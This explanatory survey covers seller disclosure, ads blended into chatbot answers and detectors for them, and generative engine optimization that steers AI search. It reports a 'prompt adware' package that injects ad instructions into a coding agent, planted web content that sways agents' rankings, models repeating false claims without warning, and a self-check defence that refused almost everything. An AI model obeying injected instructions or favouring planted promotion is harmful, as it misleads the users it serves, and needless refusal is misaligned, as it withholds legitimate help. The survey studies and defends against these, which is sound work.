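Milgrom proved that when buyers act sensibly on whatever they hear, the salesman ends up disclosing everything relevant to the purchase. Economists call this unravelling. Such buyers also assume the worst that is consistent with a vague claim. If a listing promises that a fryer "meets or exceeds" a noise standard, the buyer should assume that it only just meets the standard.

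Silence is harder to interpret when the buyer has time for only a few facts. For this case, Milgrom found an equilibrium in which the salesman reports the most favourable facts and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Suppose a fryer has ten independent qualities, each equally likely to score anything from 0 to 1, and the listing gives three scores: 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80. A naive buyer might expect all ten to average 0.88. A vigilant buyer assumes that the other seven lie between 0 and 0.80, with an average of 0.40, and so expects all ten to average about 0.55.

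Unravelling can also stop early if the seller may have nothing to disclose and cannot prove it. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* calls this a second layer of uncertainty, because the buyer doesn't know what the seller knows. Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, cover this case and several others in one theory. If quietness scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a share q of sellers never measured theirs, the standard equation in their paper implies that sellers hide any score below √q/(1 + √q). If 10% of sellers have no measurement, sellers of the loudest 24% of measured fryers can hide among them. Even if only 1% have none, the loudest 9% stay hidden.

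Disclosure may also cost money. Suppose a certified noise test costs a tenth of the difference in value between the best and worst fryers, with values again spread evenly. Sellers of the worst fifth then stay silent, because the test would cost them more than it would add to the price. But Bertomeu and colleagues show that if very bad products are common enough, silence can look so bad that every seller prefers to pay for the test.

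Finally, buyers may not be sceptical enough. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this with people in a simple disclosure game. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they got repeated feedback. Researchers are beginning to build similar tests for language models. *Verification Required* (2026) includes games in which a sender can omit or invent facts and a receiver can pay to check them.

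An assistant could apply Milgrom's argument by listing the facts that most sellers of air fryers provide and checking each listing for gaps. A seller's motives are a reason to suspect that a figure is "missing not at random", as statisticians call it. The assistant also has to consider whether the seller would know the figure and could publish it cheaply, and whether it has seen the whole page itself. A missing noise level on a large manufacturer's product page is much stronger evidence of a loud fan than the same gap in a search result, which may be cut short.

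## Detecting advertising

Shoppers can allow for a seller's motives only if they know the message comes from the seller. This was fairly easy to recognize when advertisements sat in their own boxes on a web page. A language model can produce a generated native ad, which is a promotion blended into an otherwise ordinary answer. For example, it might explain how to clean an air fryer and add that one brand's basket hardly needs scrubbing. It can also slightly favor a brand whenever it chooses between products, in which case no particular part of the answer is an advertisement.

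### Blocking separate advertisements

Traditional ad blockers compare what a web page tries to load with filter lists, which contain the addresses of known ad servers and patterns common in ad addresses. Some blockers stop the page from loading the scripts that contact ad servers, while others let the scripts load but block their requests (Schmidt, Zelch and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting Generated Native Ads in Conversational Search*).

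A publisher can get around a filter list by moving its ads to a new address, or to the one that serves its articles. Researchers therefore trained classifiers on the structure of pages. AdGraph, a system from 2018, recorded which script created each part of a page and what that part requested, then learned which patterns were typical of ads. But publishers also control the structure of their pages and can rearrange the code without changing what visitors see.

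Visual ad blockers avoid this problem by examining the page as it appears on the screen. They look for pictures that resemble ads, or for the small logos that label ads. In 2019, Tramèr and colleagues fooled all seven detectors they attacked with adversarial examples, which they made by slightly altering ads, logos or ordinary content. In one attack, a user could post an altered image on Facebook that made the blocker hide someone else's post. Publishers also have an advantage, because they can download the blocker and test their ads against it before anyone sees them.

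### Advertising in chatbots in late 2026

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them.

ChatGPT shows ads separately from its answers. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, users of the Free and Go plans may see one labeled ad unit below an answer. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image. If several ads are eligible, the company ranks them by factors that include relevance and advertisers' bids. It does not place ads near sensitive topics such as health or politics. ChatGPT has no access to an ad unless the user shares it.

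The label on ads in ChatGPT originally read "Sponsored". *ChatGPT Ads* (2026), a page on a German marketing site, reports that OpenAI shortened it to "Ad" in June 2026 and moved it to the right-hand side. In September the company began testing a format called Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes how the user clicks an ad and then chats with an agent that the advertiser sponsors.

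OpenAI promises in its launch post, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Users can see an ad's label and box, but they can't tell from reading an answer whether OpenAI is keeping this promise.

*Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) cites announcements and news reports that Google, Microsoft and Perplexity are also introducing advertising. Heineking and colleagues know of no public collection of real ads that a language model has blended into its answers, so researchers have had to make their own.

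### Building a detector for blended ads

Schmidt and colleagues built the first of the two main datasets, Webis Generated Native Ads 2024. They collected 4,868 search queries on ten commercial topics, such as banking and holidays, and sent each query twice to the AI search engines YouChat and Microsoft Copilot. This gave them 11,303 usable answers. GPT-4 then inserted ads for suitable products into copies of the answers. The researchers kept the 6,041 copies in which the model had changed only one sentence.

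One detection method trains two small language models, MiniLM and MPNet, to classify pairs of neighbouring sentences. One training pair contains a sentence with an ad and the sentence next to it, and the matching pair contains the same neighbour and the original sentence without the ad. The models learn to tell the pairs apart, partly from promotional wording and partly from how well the sentences fit together. To check a new answer, the detector examines each pair of neighbouring sentences in turn.

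On a test set covering all ten topics, MiniLM found 91% of the answers with ads (its recall), and 99% of the answers it flagged contained ads (its precision). On topics missing from its training data, recall stayed at 89% or more but precision fell to between 73% and 96%, so the unfamiliar topics mainly caused false alarms.

GPT-4 was much worse at finding the ads it had written. Without any training for the task, it reached a recall of 77% and a precision of 48%. But when three people examined 50 of its false alarms, at least two of them judged in 26 cases that the answer did contain advertising. The search engines had apparently picked up promotional language from companies' own websites. These answers are still labeled "no ad" in the dataset, which is a form of label noise. If the same share of all GPT-4's false alarms were counted as correct, its precision would rise to about 75%.

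The trained detectors also learned some of the wording that GPT-4 tended to use when writing the ads. When a product didn't fit the answer well, GPT-4 often introduced it with "for those who", a phrase that appeared in 399 of the ads. A detector that relies on this phrase will fail as soon as advertisers instruct their model to avoid it.

The larger dataset, Webis Generated Native Ads 2025, has 30,731 answers from four AI search engines and 13,996 copies of those answers with ads added. Several language models inserted the ads, which promote products from real sponsored search results. Each token is tagged as part of the advertised item, the advertiser's name, the rest of the ad or the ordinary answer. A further mark shows whether the token begins or continues a tagged passage. A token classifier learns to assign these tags and flags an answer if it finds any part of an ad.

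### Changing the style of the ads

Heineking and colleagues used the 2025 dataset to test what happens when advertisers change their style. They drew on marketing research to distinguish overt ads from covert ones, and rational appeals from emotional ones. Ads for an imaginary air fryer, the Crispo, could look like this:

| | Rational appeal | Emotional appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | "The Crispo is the best choice here, because it holds 5.5 litres and costs £20 less than its rivals." | "Fall in love with family dinners again with the wonderful Crispo!" |
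| Covert | "Ceramic baskets, like the one in the Crispo, need less oil." | "Sunday lunch can feel less of a chore with a Crispo on the counter." |

The team trained seven detectors on the original ads. Three classified pairs of sentences and two tagged tokens. The other two were simpler programs that a phone could easily run. One was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and its only input was which words a sentence contained. The other was a support-vector machine (SVM), which used an average of the words' numerical representations.

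For the test, they kept the 1,904 answers that had contained ads and replaced only the ads. The product, its claimed qualities and the rest of the answer stayed the same. They wrote a prompt for each of the four styles and gave it to the original ad-writing models and to a newer group that included GPT-5-mini, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b. The prompt for covert, rational ads asked the model to hide the promotion as smoothly as possible and banned openings such as "for those". The table gives each detector's recall on the original ads and on those by the newer models:

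| Detector | Original ads | Overt, emotional | Overt, rational | Covert, emotional | Covert, rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM, sentence pairs | 93.8% | 93.2% | 80.5% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| MPNet, sentence pairs | 92.6% | 94.9% | 80.9% | 74.3% | 59.2% |
| ModernBERT, sentence pairs | 97.7% | 99.2% | 94.2% | 90.2% | 80.8% |
| BERT, tokens | 98.3% | 99.1% | 97.3% | 92.6% | 90.5% |
| ModernBERT, tokens | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.8% | 98.9% |
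| Random forest | 91.4% | 71.1% | 67.4% | 43.1% | 43.0% |
| SVM | 81.2% | 72.4% | 62.7% | 55.2% | 50.8% |

Covert ads were harder for every detector to find than overt ones. Emotional ads were usually easier to find than rational ones, perhaps because creating a mood takes extra words. Style affected detection more than the choice of ad-writing model did. MiniLM still found 87.1% of the ads when newer models wrote them from the original prompts, but only 70.9% when the original models wrote covert, rational ads.

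The best token classifier missed 3 of the 1,904 original ads and about 21 of the covert, rational ads generated by the newer models. A similar sentence-pair detector, also based on ModernBERT, missed about 19% of the same ads. Much of the token classifier's advantage probably comes from processing the whole answer at once, which Heineking and colleagues suggest helps it connect a flattering adjective with a product name elsewhere in the text.

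These results may not carry over to real advertising, because all the ads were synthetic. A language model inserted each one into a finished answer written by another system, so the detectors may have learned to detect a change of writer as well as a promotion. Inserting neutral sentences in the same way would show how much the detectors rely on that change. If a chatbot planned the ad and the answer together, there might be no such change. The advertisers in the experiment also changed their style without checking whether each ad evaded detection. A real advertiser with a copy of the detector could keep rewriting an ad until it evaded detection.

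### When few answers contain ads

Ads were also far more common in the test than they are likely to be in most people's conversations. The test set had 1,904 answers with ads and 4,316 without, a base rate of 31%. As with fake reviews, a lower base rate would mean lower precision.

In the tests, MiniLM found 1,785 of the original ads with a precision of 97.6%, so it must have flagged about 44 clean answers, a false-positive rate of 1.0%. The ModernBERT token classifier found 1,901 ads with a precision of 99.5%, which implies about ten false positives, or 0.23% of clean answers.

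Now suppose that 100 of every 10,000 answers contain an ad. MiniLM flags about 94 of them, along with 1.02% of the 9,900 clean answers, which is about 101:

94 / (94 + 101) ≈ 0.48.

The token classifier flags nearly all 100 ads and about 23 clean answers, so its precision is about 0.81. The same calculation for other base rates gives:

| Share of answers with ads | MiniLM | ModernBERT token classifier | Random forest |
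|---|---|---|---|
| 31% (the test set) | 98% | 99.5% | 88% |
| 10% | 91% | 98% | 65% |
| 1% | 48% | 81% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 30% | 2% |

If the ads are covert and rational, MiniLM's precision at a base rate of 1% falls further, to about 38%, because it finds fewer ads but raises as many false alarms.

To reach 95% precision at this base rate, a detector that finds nearly every ad could flag only about one clean answer in 1,900. The test set's 4,316 clean answers are too few to confirm such a low rate, since they would produce only two or three false alarms. Developers of an ad blocker would need to test it on tens of thousands of clean answers.

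They could also run the detector only where ads are likely. If 1% of all answers contain ads, and all of these are among the 10% of answers about products, then 10% of product answers contain ads, and MiniLM's precision on them would be about 91%. The measured false-positive rates probably apply best to product questions, because most queries in the dataset are commercial. The tests don't measure how often the detectors would raise false alarms about poems or homework.

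### Do people notice blended ads?

People often miss native ads in ordinary media, and Schmidt and colleagues cite a user study in which participants also had difficulty spotting them in AI-generated search results. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes two larger experiments by Salvi and colleagues, in which a total of 2,012 people chose e-books, a random fifth of which were sponsored. With a traditional search page, participants chose sponsored books 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance. With a language model as the interface, they chose them 61.2% of the time, and most did not notice the steering.

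People do much better when they know what to look for. The three people who checked GPT-4's false alarms also read 50 answers with ads that GPT-4 had missed, and by majority vote they recognized 47 of the ads. But the ads in that dataset were fairly simple, and someone who has just asked for help with a purchase is unlikely to read the answer as carefully as an annotator.

An ad blocker could highlight the suspicious passage and leave the decision to the user. Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment in which coloured highlighting helped people recognize possibly false information in AI answers. But they also cite product placement research in which the advertising still worked on people who had been warned beforehand. If blended ads work the same way, the blocker would have to remove the passage or rewrite the answer.

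Removing an ad requires knowing exactly where it starts and ends, and the detectors are worse at this. Heineking and colleagues counted a passage as found only if the classifier tagged every token in it correctly. The ModernBERT token classifier found 82% of the tagged passages in the original ads and 69% in covert, rational ads written by the newer models. A blocker with this accuracy would sometimes leave part of an ad in place or delete useful advice next to it.

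### When there is no ad passage to find

Advertisers can also pay to influence the whole answer, and several auction proposals describe how this could work. In some, advertisers bid for a place in the text, such as a paragraph, or for more prominent treatment. A detector could still find the resulting passage.

In the token auction that Dütting and colleagues proposed in 2024, advertisers instead bid to change the probabilities from which a language model draws its next word. Each advertiser has an agent with its own preferred probabilities. The system combines them, giving more influence to higher bids. A weighted average is a simple way to do this:

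q(w) = Σ bᵢ × pᵢ(w) / Σ bᵢ,

where pᵢ(w) is the probability that agent i gives to word w, and bᵢ is its bid.

Suppose an assistant about to name an air fryer would name the Crispo 20% of the time without advertising. Crispo's agent always chooses "Crispo", and its bid gives it a tenth of the total weight. The probability of naming the Crispo rises to 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 100% = 28%. Of every 28 answers that recommend the Crispo, 20 would have done so anyway. The wording may be identical in all 28, so even a perfect reader could not pick out the eight that the advertiser paid for.

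Soumalias and colleagues proposed a related method that limits how far advertisers' bids can move the answers from those of an unbiased model. This protects users from the worst distortions but makes the remaining bias harder to detect.

The bias does become detectable when many answers are compared. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 28%, at the usual 5% significance level, an auditor would need about 440 answers produced with the bid and 440 without it. Detecting a rise from 20% to 22% would take about 6,500 of each. An ad blocker that sees one person's conversations can't collect that many comparable answers, so a regulator, a research group or the company itself would have to do the testing.

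The auditor also needs to know how the assistant would answer without advertising. If a chatbot has plans with and without ads, the auditor can ask the same questions on both, but the answers may also differ because the plans use different models or settings. Another option is to compare answers from before and after a company starts to advertise, but the product or its reviews may have changed in the meantime.

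### Auditing a sales assistant

Liu designed an audit, TourMart, for travel assistants that earn different commissions from different hotels and airlines. It works as follows:

1. A language model that plays the travel agent has instructions to maximize commission. It recommends a package to a traveller and writes a message about it.
2. A fixed template describes the same package, giving only its price, commission rate and extras.
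3. A second language model plays the traveller. It reads each version separately and rates how well the package fits, how far it trusts the message, how risky the package seems and how urgent the decision feels.
4. A formula uses the ratings to decide whether the traveller books.
5. The audit compares the two decisions for each traveller and package.

The traveller books if

(u − p) + A ≥ τ × b,

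where u is the value of the package to the traveller, p its price, b the traveller's budget, and τ the surplus the traveller requires as a share of the budget. The adjustment A depends on the message:

A = λ × b × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency).

Liu set λ to 1 and limited A to 5% of the budget in either direction. For someone with £1,000 to spend, a message that raises the fit rating by 0.5 is worth £15, so it can change only a close decision.

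The audit covered 143 pairs of messages. With Qwen-14B as the traveller, 12 pairs led to a booking only after the sales message and one only after the template, so the booking rate was (12 − 1)/143, or 7.7 percentage points, higher with the sales message. If the sales message had no effect, each of these 13 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.003. With Llama-3.1-8B, the split was five to none, a difference of 3.5 points that was not statistically significant. In a later run with 270 pairs, it was eight to none, a significant difference of 3.0 points.

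Liu states that these figures come from a simulation and are not direct evidence about customers of real travel sites. They also apply only to borderline decisions, because the audit selected packages that the traveller was close to accepting or rejecting. Matching the pairs differently changed the size of the effect.

A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the commission. Almost any friendly description might sell more packages than a bare template. A better comparison would be messages from the same model when it is instructed to serve the traveller. The audit also uses the same package in both versions, so it measures how persuasively the assistant sells a package, but not whether it picks packages that pay more. A company could test this by randomly changing which of two similar packages pays the higher commission and counting how often the assistant recommends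 each. Outsiders usually can't do this, because they don't control the commissions.

### What disclosure can cover

Many jurisdictions require companies to disclose advertising. Heineking and colleagues note that the disclosure often doesn't have to be prominent, and that some publishers hide it in fine print or pale lettering because native ads work better when readers don't recognize them.

Liu lists several rules that could apply to AI sales assistants, including the US Federal Trade Commission's guides on endorsements, China's 2022 provisions on recommendation algorithms, and Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 25 prohibits interfaces that distort people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Article 26 requires online platforms to label each advertisement and identify the advertiser. Liu mainly criticizes such rules for prohibiting manipulation without explaining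 how to measure it.

Labels also suit some forms of advertising better than others. A company can label a separate ad box, or an ad blended into an answer if it knows which sentence is the ad. But when an assistant reduces ten hotels to a single recommendation, Liu points out, no listing is left to label. If bids have shifted the probabilities of every word, the company could only put a general notice on the whole answer. To be useful, that notice would probably have to name the advertisers and indicate roughly how much their bids changed the chance of a recommendation. Even then, a label may not make AI buyers much more cautious. In the experiment by Allouah and colleagues, they penalized "Sponsored" products only slightly.

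### Ads in an agent's instructions

Advertising can also come from someone other than the chatbot's provider. In November 2026, the security company Check Point reported a case of "prompt adware", a term that its *Prompt Adware* (2026) introduced for lasting changes to an AI agent's trusted instructions, often for commercial purposes.

*Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* (Drimel, 2026) describes a package called Haiou, which is promoted as a way to remove the restrictions on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The package also changes the instructions that Codex follows in every session, so that an ordinary greeting triggers an advertisement for another company's AI gateway, a service that passes requests on to language models. The package's developer seems to have tried the same thing with Anthropic's Claude Code, but in Check Point's tests Claude Code recognized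 the injected instruction and declined to follow it. Check Point did not see Haiou steal any data, and the gateway is not known to be malicious.

An advertisement in reply to "hello" is easy to notice, but Drimel warns that the same method could quietly bias an agent's technical advice or recommendations. Such bias would be as hard to detect from single answers as a shift in word probabilities. The instructions that cause it are easier to find, because they are plain text in a file on the user's computer. Malware scanners may ignore this file because it contains no code, but the user can compare it with an earlier copy after installing anything that works with the agent.

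## Handling web content written to win recommendations

A company can influence what a chatbot recommends without having access to the chatbot or its instructions. It can publish web pages that the chatbot is likely to find and use. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing web content so that AI assistants cite or recommend it. Some GEO only makes useful pages clearer, but some is covert advertising or fraud.

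### Where a page can influence an answer

An assistant with web search answers "Which air fryer should I buy?" in four stages:

1. Retrieval: the assistant decides whether to search, and a search program collects pages that match the question.
2. Ranking: a second program, the reranker, puts the pages in order.
3. Selection: the top few pages go into the language model's input.
4. Writing: the model decides which pages to use, which to cite and how much space to give each.

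A page must get through every stage to appear in an answer. Suppose an assistant runs a search for 80% of such questions, selects a certain page in 10% of its searches, and cites the page half the times it selects it. The page then appears in 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 4% of answers. Rewriting the page in a way that raises its citation rate to 70% but lowers its selection rate to 6% reduces the total to about 3.4%.

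*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, uses this kind of breakdown to explain why claims about GEO conflict. Marketers often promise gains of "up to 40%", a figure from the 2024 paper that introduced the term GEO. In that paper's experiment, the model already had five pages in its input, and adding quotations to one page raised its position-weighted share of the answer from 19.3% to 27.2%. The experiment didn't measure whether a search program would find the page.

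When a later test restored the retrieval and ranking stages, rewriting only a page's main text reduced its citations by about 6%. In another benchmark that Martinez reviews, only three of 54 combinations of method and subject significantly improved a page's position, and the gains shrank as more competitors used the same methods.

*GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on the same 729 targets. The most effective methods repeatedly queried the deployed system and kept the changes that worked. Switching evaluation scripts changed the measured gains five-fold, so a single percentage from a GEO vendor means little.

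### Clarity, concealed promotion and false claims

The maker of the imaginary Crispo fryer could try to win recommendations by moving the capacity and price to the top of its product page, which helps people as well as machines. It could pay for a ranking that looks independent and puts the Crispo first, which is concealed promotion even if every stated fact is true. It could also publish results from a laboratory test that never took place.

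Martinez proposes four tests for telling honest optimization from manipulation:

- The facts and their qualifications stay true.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs its reader and contains no hidden commands to a model.
- The page discloses any commercial interest and treats competitors fairly.

The clearer product page passes all four. The paid ranking fails the last, and the invented laboratory test fails the first two.

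Some cases are harder to classify. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, note that models favour text that closely matches the user's question. A shop that claims to "sell the best and cheapest smartphones" may win a recommendation even if the claim is false. Ordinary search engine optimization treats matching the customer's words as good practice. According to Martinez, the strategies in their experiments raised the recommendation rate of a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%.

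Text can also promote a brand without making any claim about it. Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, added one neutral mention of an invented brand to each of 1,000 informational articles. The brand then appeared in up to 62.7% of answers to questions that hadn't named it, and in up to 75.9% of answers when the search retrieved the passage that mentioned it. The figures would probably be much lower on the real web, because the search covered a small collection that always included the altered article.

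### A network of paid articles

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHUNTER*, mapped a commercial GEO operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, which published them through accounts on the video platform Bilibili and the news platform 360kuai. These were the only articles the researchers knew for certain to be paid. They used the two accounts as seeds and searched for others:

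1. Collect an account's articles and have a language model pick out possible clients from the titles.
2. Keep names that are specific, clearly promoted and rare in ordinary writing.
3. Search the platforms for other accounts with those names in their titles.
4. Accept an account if it has published since the start of 2025 and shows at least one sign of coordination. The signs are promoting several clients, sharing titles with another account that promotes the same client, and posting about a client within a day of at least two other accounts.
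5. Repeat the process with the accepted accounts.

The search also covered Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the search company Baidu, and ended with 3,755 accounts. Tang and colleagues collected articles from 2,016 of them and excluded 31 genuine news outlets. They used title patterns, a text classifier and the accounts' histories to classify 466,357 articles from the remaining 1,985 accounts as paid placements. Only 11% of the placements name an identified client in the title. A person who checked 153 articles agreed with 89% of the labels.

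The evidence that each account belongs to the network is weaker than it first appears. In a check of 72 accounts, 92.3% of those the rule accepted belonged to the network, but accepting every account would have scored 90%, because 65 of the 72 belonged. The rule also accepted five of the seven unconnected accounts, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to show how well the rule excludes such accounts.

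The evidence of coordination is stronger. For the typical smaller client on Bilibili, accounts shared 61.5% of their active weeks with another account posting about the same client. When the researchers shifted the weeks at random, the figure was 29.4%. One title template, for a "top ten" of anti-wrinkle products, appeared 751 times on 215 accounts. When pairs of accounts on different platforms copied each other's titles, the median delay was 32 minutes.

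The articles seem to be written mainly for machines, since the median Bilibili account that posted them had nine followers. Most placements for smaller clients promoted ordinary goods and services. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, ranked lists and similar buying guides rose from 16% of placements in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

### What the citations and names show

To find out whether assistants use these articles, Tang and colleagues asked nine of them for recommendations in nine product or service categories that the network targets. The answers cited 1,580 different pages that the researchers could retrieve. They traced these pages to the network at three levels, each of which includes the one before:

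| Level | A cited page counts if | All nine assistants | Baidu's Wenxin | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | its author is a network account | 4.5% | 18% | 0% |
| Extended | its title closely matches a network article for the same client, or its byline names a network account | 7.2% | 22% | 0% |
| Broad | its title or text names the client | 20% | 38% | 16% |

The strict level misses copies on other websites, while the broad level includes genuine reviews. All of ChatGPT's 16% comes from pages that only name a client, so it may reflect honest coverage. Wenxin's high figures are harder to attribute to honest coverage. It took 27% of its citations from Baijiahao, which belongs to the same company as Wenxin.

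The shares apply only to questions that the network was trying to influence. The ChatGPT and Gemini results come from older models that the researchers accessed through APIs, so the current apps may behave differently.

A second test covered 14 clients with long-running campaigns. Eight assistants named the client in 52% of 334 answers and the category's leading brand in 68%. The difference was not statistically significant once the researchers allowed for variation between questions.

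The 52% doesn't prove that the articles worked, because nobody knows how often the assistants would have named the clients without them, and some clients also have independent coverage. The number of articles that a client had published in the previous year showed no relation to how often assistants named it, and a separate test of 40 clients found none either. In the first test, assistants named the client in 59% of answers that cited a page naming it and in 15% of other answers, but genuine reviews could produce the same pattern.

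Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that their work demonstrates that such placements are effective. This overstates their evidence, which they describe elsewhere in the paper as showing only associations. To measure the effect, researchers could invent 20 brands, publish articles about a random ten, and compare how often assistants recommend the brands in each group.

In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service that, within days, got major assistants to recommend a fictitious product as the best in its category. The product had no real reputation that could explain the result, but we can't tell from one demonstration how often the method succeeds.

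### Questions that few pages answer

A web page can influence an answer more easily when there is little else to read on the subject. A data void is a search term or question that few reliable pages cover. A fryer maker could create one by inventing a name for its heating system, since a shopper who searched for that name would find only the maker's pages.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, created 56 voids with harmless fabricated claims, such as that small aircraft are always red. They published one page for each and asked three assistants about it in neutral, excited and sceptical wording. The page's content or a link to it appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. Where they published the page made a large difference:

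| Site that hosted the page | Gemini | ChatGPT | Perplexity's Sonar Pro | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than six years old | 78% | 38% | 52% | 56% |
| New, with the page submitted to Google | 14% | 43% | 30% | 29% |
| New, with no submission | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Adding statistics, citations, a summary and other GEO features had no detectable effect. The test could rule out a doubling of the odds but not a smaller benefit, partly because only ten pages lacked these features. Claims tied to recent news did best, and loaded questions about conspiracies did worst.

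Sceptical questions did little to keep the page out of answers. It appeared in 28% of answers to sceptical questions and 31% of answers to neutral ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. An answer can cite such a page in order to doubt it, but 73% of the answers that used or cited one gave no warning. Sceptical wording had a larger effect on warnings, raising the share of these answers that included one from 16% to 41%.

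An assistant that finds only one document can't expose a false claim by comparing sources. It can still tell the user that it found only one page, from a site it has no information about.

### Advertising aimed at agents

Advertisers can also target agents that search and choose for users. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota et al., 2026) tested ads that combine a technically true product listing with misleading material elsewhere on the web. The listing contains no instructions and breaks no platform rule. The method exploits behaviour that developers want, including looking up unfamiliar things and protecting users from possible harm, and can lead an agent to rate competing products lower.

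The agents ranked seven items at a time from one of four categories: beauty products, supplements, jobs and rental homes. When the misleading material appeared as a search result, the Claude models and Gemini 3.1 Pro were vulnerable in most of these categories, but GPT-5.4 and the Grok models tended to rank the advertised item no higher than usual. The researchers supplied the search results themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether a real search would find the planted material.

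Most models recognized almost all of this material as fake when asked directly, but Claude Opus 4.8 flagged manipulation in at most 10% of cases while ranking. Telling agents to distrust anything unfamiliar would also make them reject real news. Given one real concept from 2026 and one invented concept, the models rated the real one as more likely to exist only 56% to 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. All 15 platforms that Davidson and colleagues surveyed banned sellers from making false claims about their own products, but none had a rule against content designed to steer an agent.

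Advertisers can also use simpler cues, such as calling a product a "best seller". *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) proposes expressing each cue's effect as a price. If the words "best seller" help a fryer as much as a £6 discount would, the cue is worth £6. Auditors can then compare cues on a common scale.

Ads can also reach agents through the tools they use. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef and Montazer (2026) examined public servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. Ads were rare, appearing on 0.57% of 101,363 open endpoints, but only 9.3% of those ads had an explicit sponsored label. Even when an ad is labeled, the agent decides whether to pass the label on to the user.

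### Why checking facts is not enough

Suppose a page correctly states the Crispo's capacity, heating time and price, repeats its name in the closing paragraph and doesn't mention that its fan is loud. A fact checker would approve every sentence. A program that checks whether an assistant's answer matches its sources would also pass an answer based on this page, because the page supports it.

The same happens with planted opinions. When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank road bikes, it described a traditional hierarchy of "one king and four queens", with one of the network's clients as king. Of the 98 references behind its answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

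Common safety filters also miss pages with false claims. In *Counter-GEO-Bench*, Zheng, Zhao and Yang (2026) took 247 questions, each with five web pages, and rewrote one page per question in two ways. One version improved the presentation and kept all the facts, while the other also added a false claim. Comparing the two separates the effect of the false claim from the effect of better presentation.

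Without a defence, the false claim succeeded 55.7% of the time on average across three open models, with hedged repetitions counting as half. Two filters that look for harmful content, Granite Guardian and Llama Guard 3, reduced this only to 54.0% and 52.5%. A third defence had the model check its own answer against the retrieved pages. With Qwen 3.5, this check blocked 8 answers based on distorted pages and 12 based on clean ones. With Llama 4, it refused almost everything.

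Zheng and colleagues suggest that a filter can strengthen an attack by removing honest passages that contradict it. With Granite Guardian as the filter, Llama 4's results were worse on 74 questions and better on 57. But the filter removed only about 17 of roughly 2,780 passages, so most of these changes were probably random.

A small detector trained on both kinds of rewrite did better. It cut the success rate to 29.2% and flagged 2.2% of passages in the honest rewrite condition. When another model wrote the distorted pages from independently written instructions, the detector reduced success from 50.6% to 34.4%. Zheng and colleagues did not test the detector against writers who knew about it and tried to evade it.

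### Reranking and comparing pages

Zheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Chen, Hong and colleagues that examined how well AI search engines resist black-hat optimization, meaning tactics that break search engines' rules. Filtering at the retrieval stage stopped 98.2% of traditional attacks, but tactics aimed at the language model still got through.

GEO Defender, which Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, introduced, targets truthful pages that someone has rewritten to attract citations. Its first part adjusts an existing reranker. Each training example contains an original page, a GEO rewrite of it and another relevant page. The training measures how the adjustment changes each page's share of the ranking score:

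r = ln(new share / old share).

If a rewritten page's share falls from 20% to 5%, r is about −1.39. Training pushes r for the rewritten page below r for the two ordinary pages, and keeps r similar for those two so that their relative order changes little.

The second part is a list of written advice on using sources, which goes into the prompt. A language model compiles the list by comparing successful and failed answers. Li and colleagues built both parts from 36 examples and tested them on 616 others, each with nine ordinary pages and one rewrite. The results with GPT-5.5 show what each part contributes:

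| Defence | Answers that used the rewritten page | Use of ordinary pages, relative to answers without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Filter for unusual text | 43.7% | 87.4% |
| Fixed warning in the prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Adjusted reranker only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Written advice only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Both parts of GEO Defender | 5.0% | 86.7% |

Across five models, GEO Defender reduced the average success rate from 50.3% to 6.2% while preserving 94.1% of the use of ordinary pages. The filter for unusual text fails because GEO rewrites are fluent. The fixed warning seems to have made GPT-5.5 less likely to use pages of any kind.

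Other defences compare the candidate pages with one another. Martinez reports that one such reranker, GRADA, cut the success of some attacks by up to about 80% with little loss of accuracy. *SCI-Defense*, by Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), compares candidates and also checks for unusual text and altered meaning. Comparing pages may work less well against a coordinated network whose pages agree with one another.

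### Looking at accounts instead of articles

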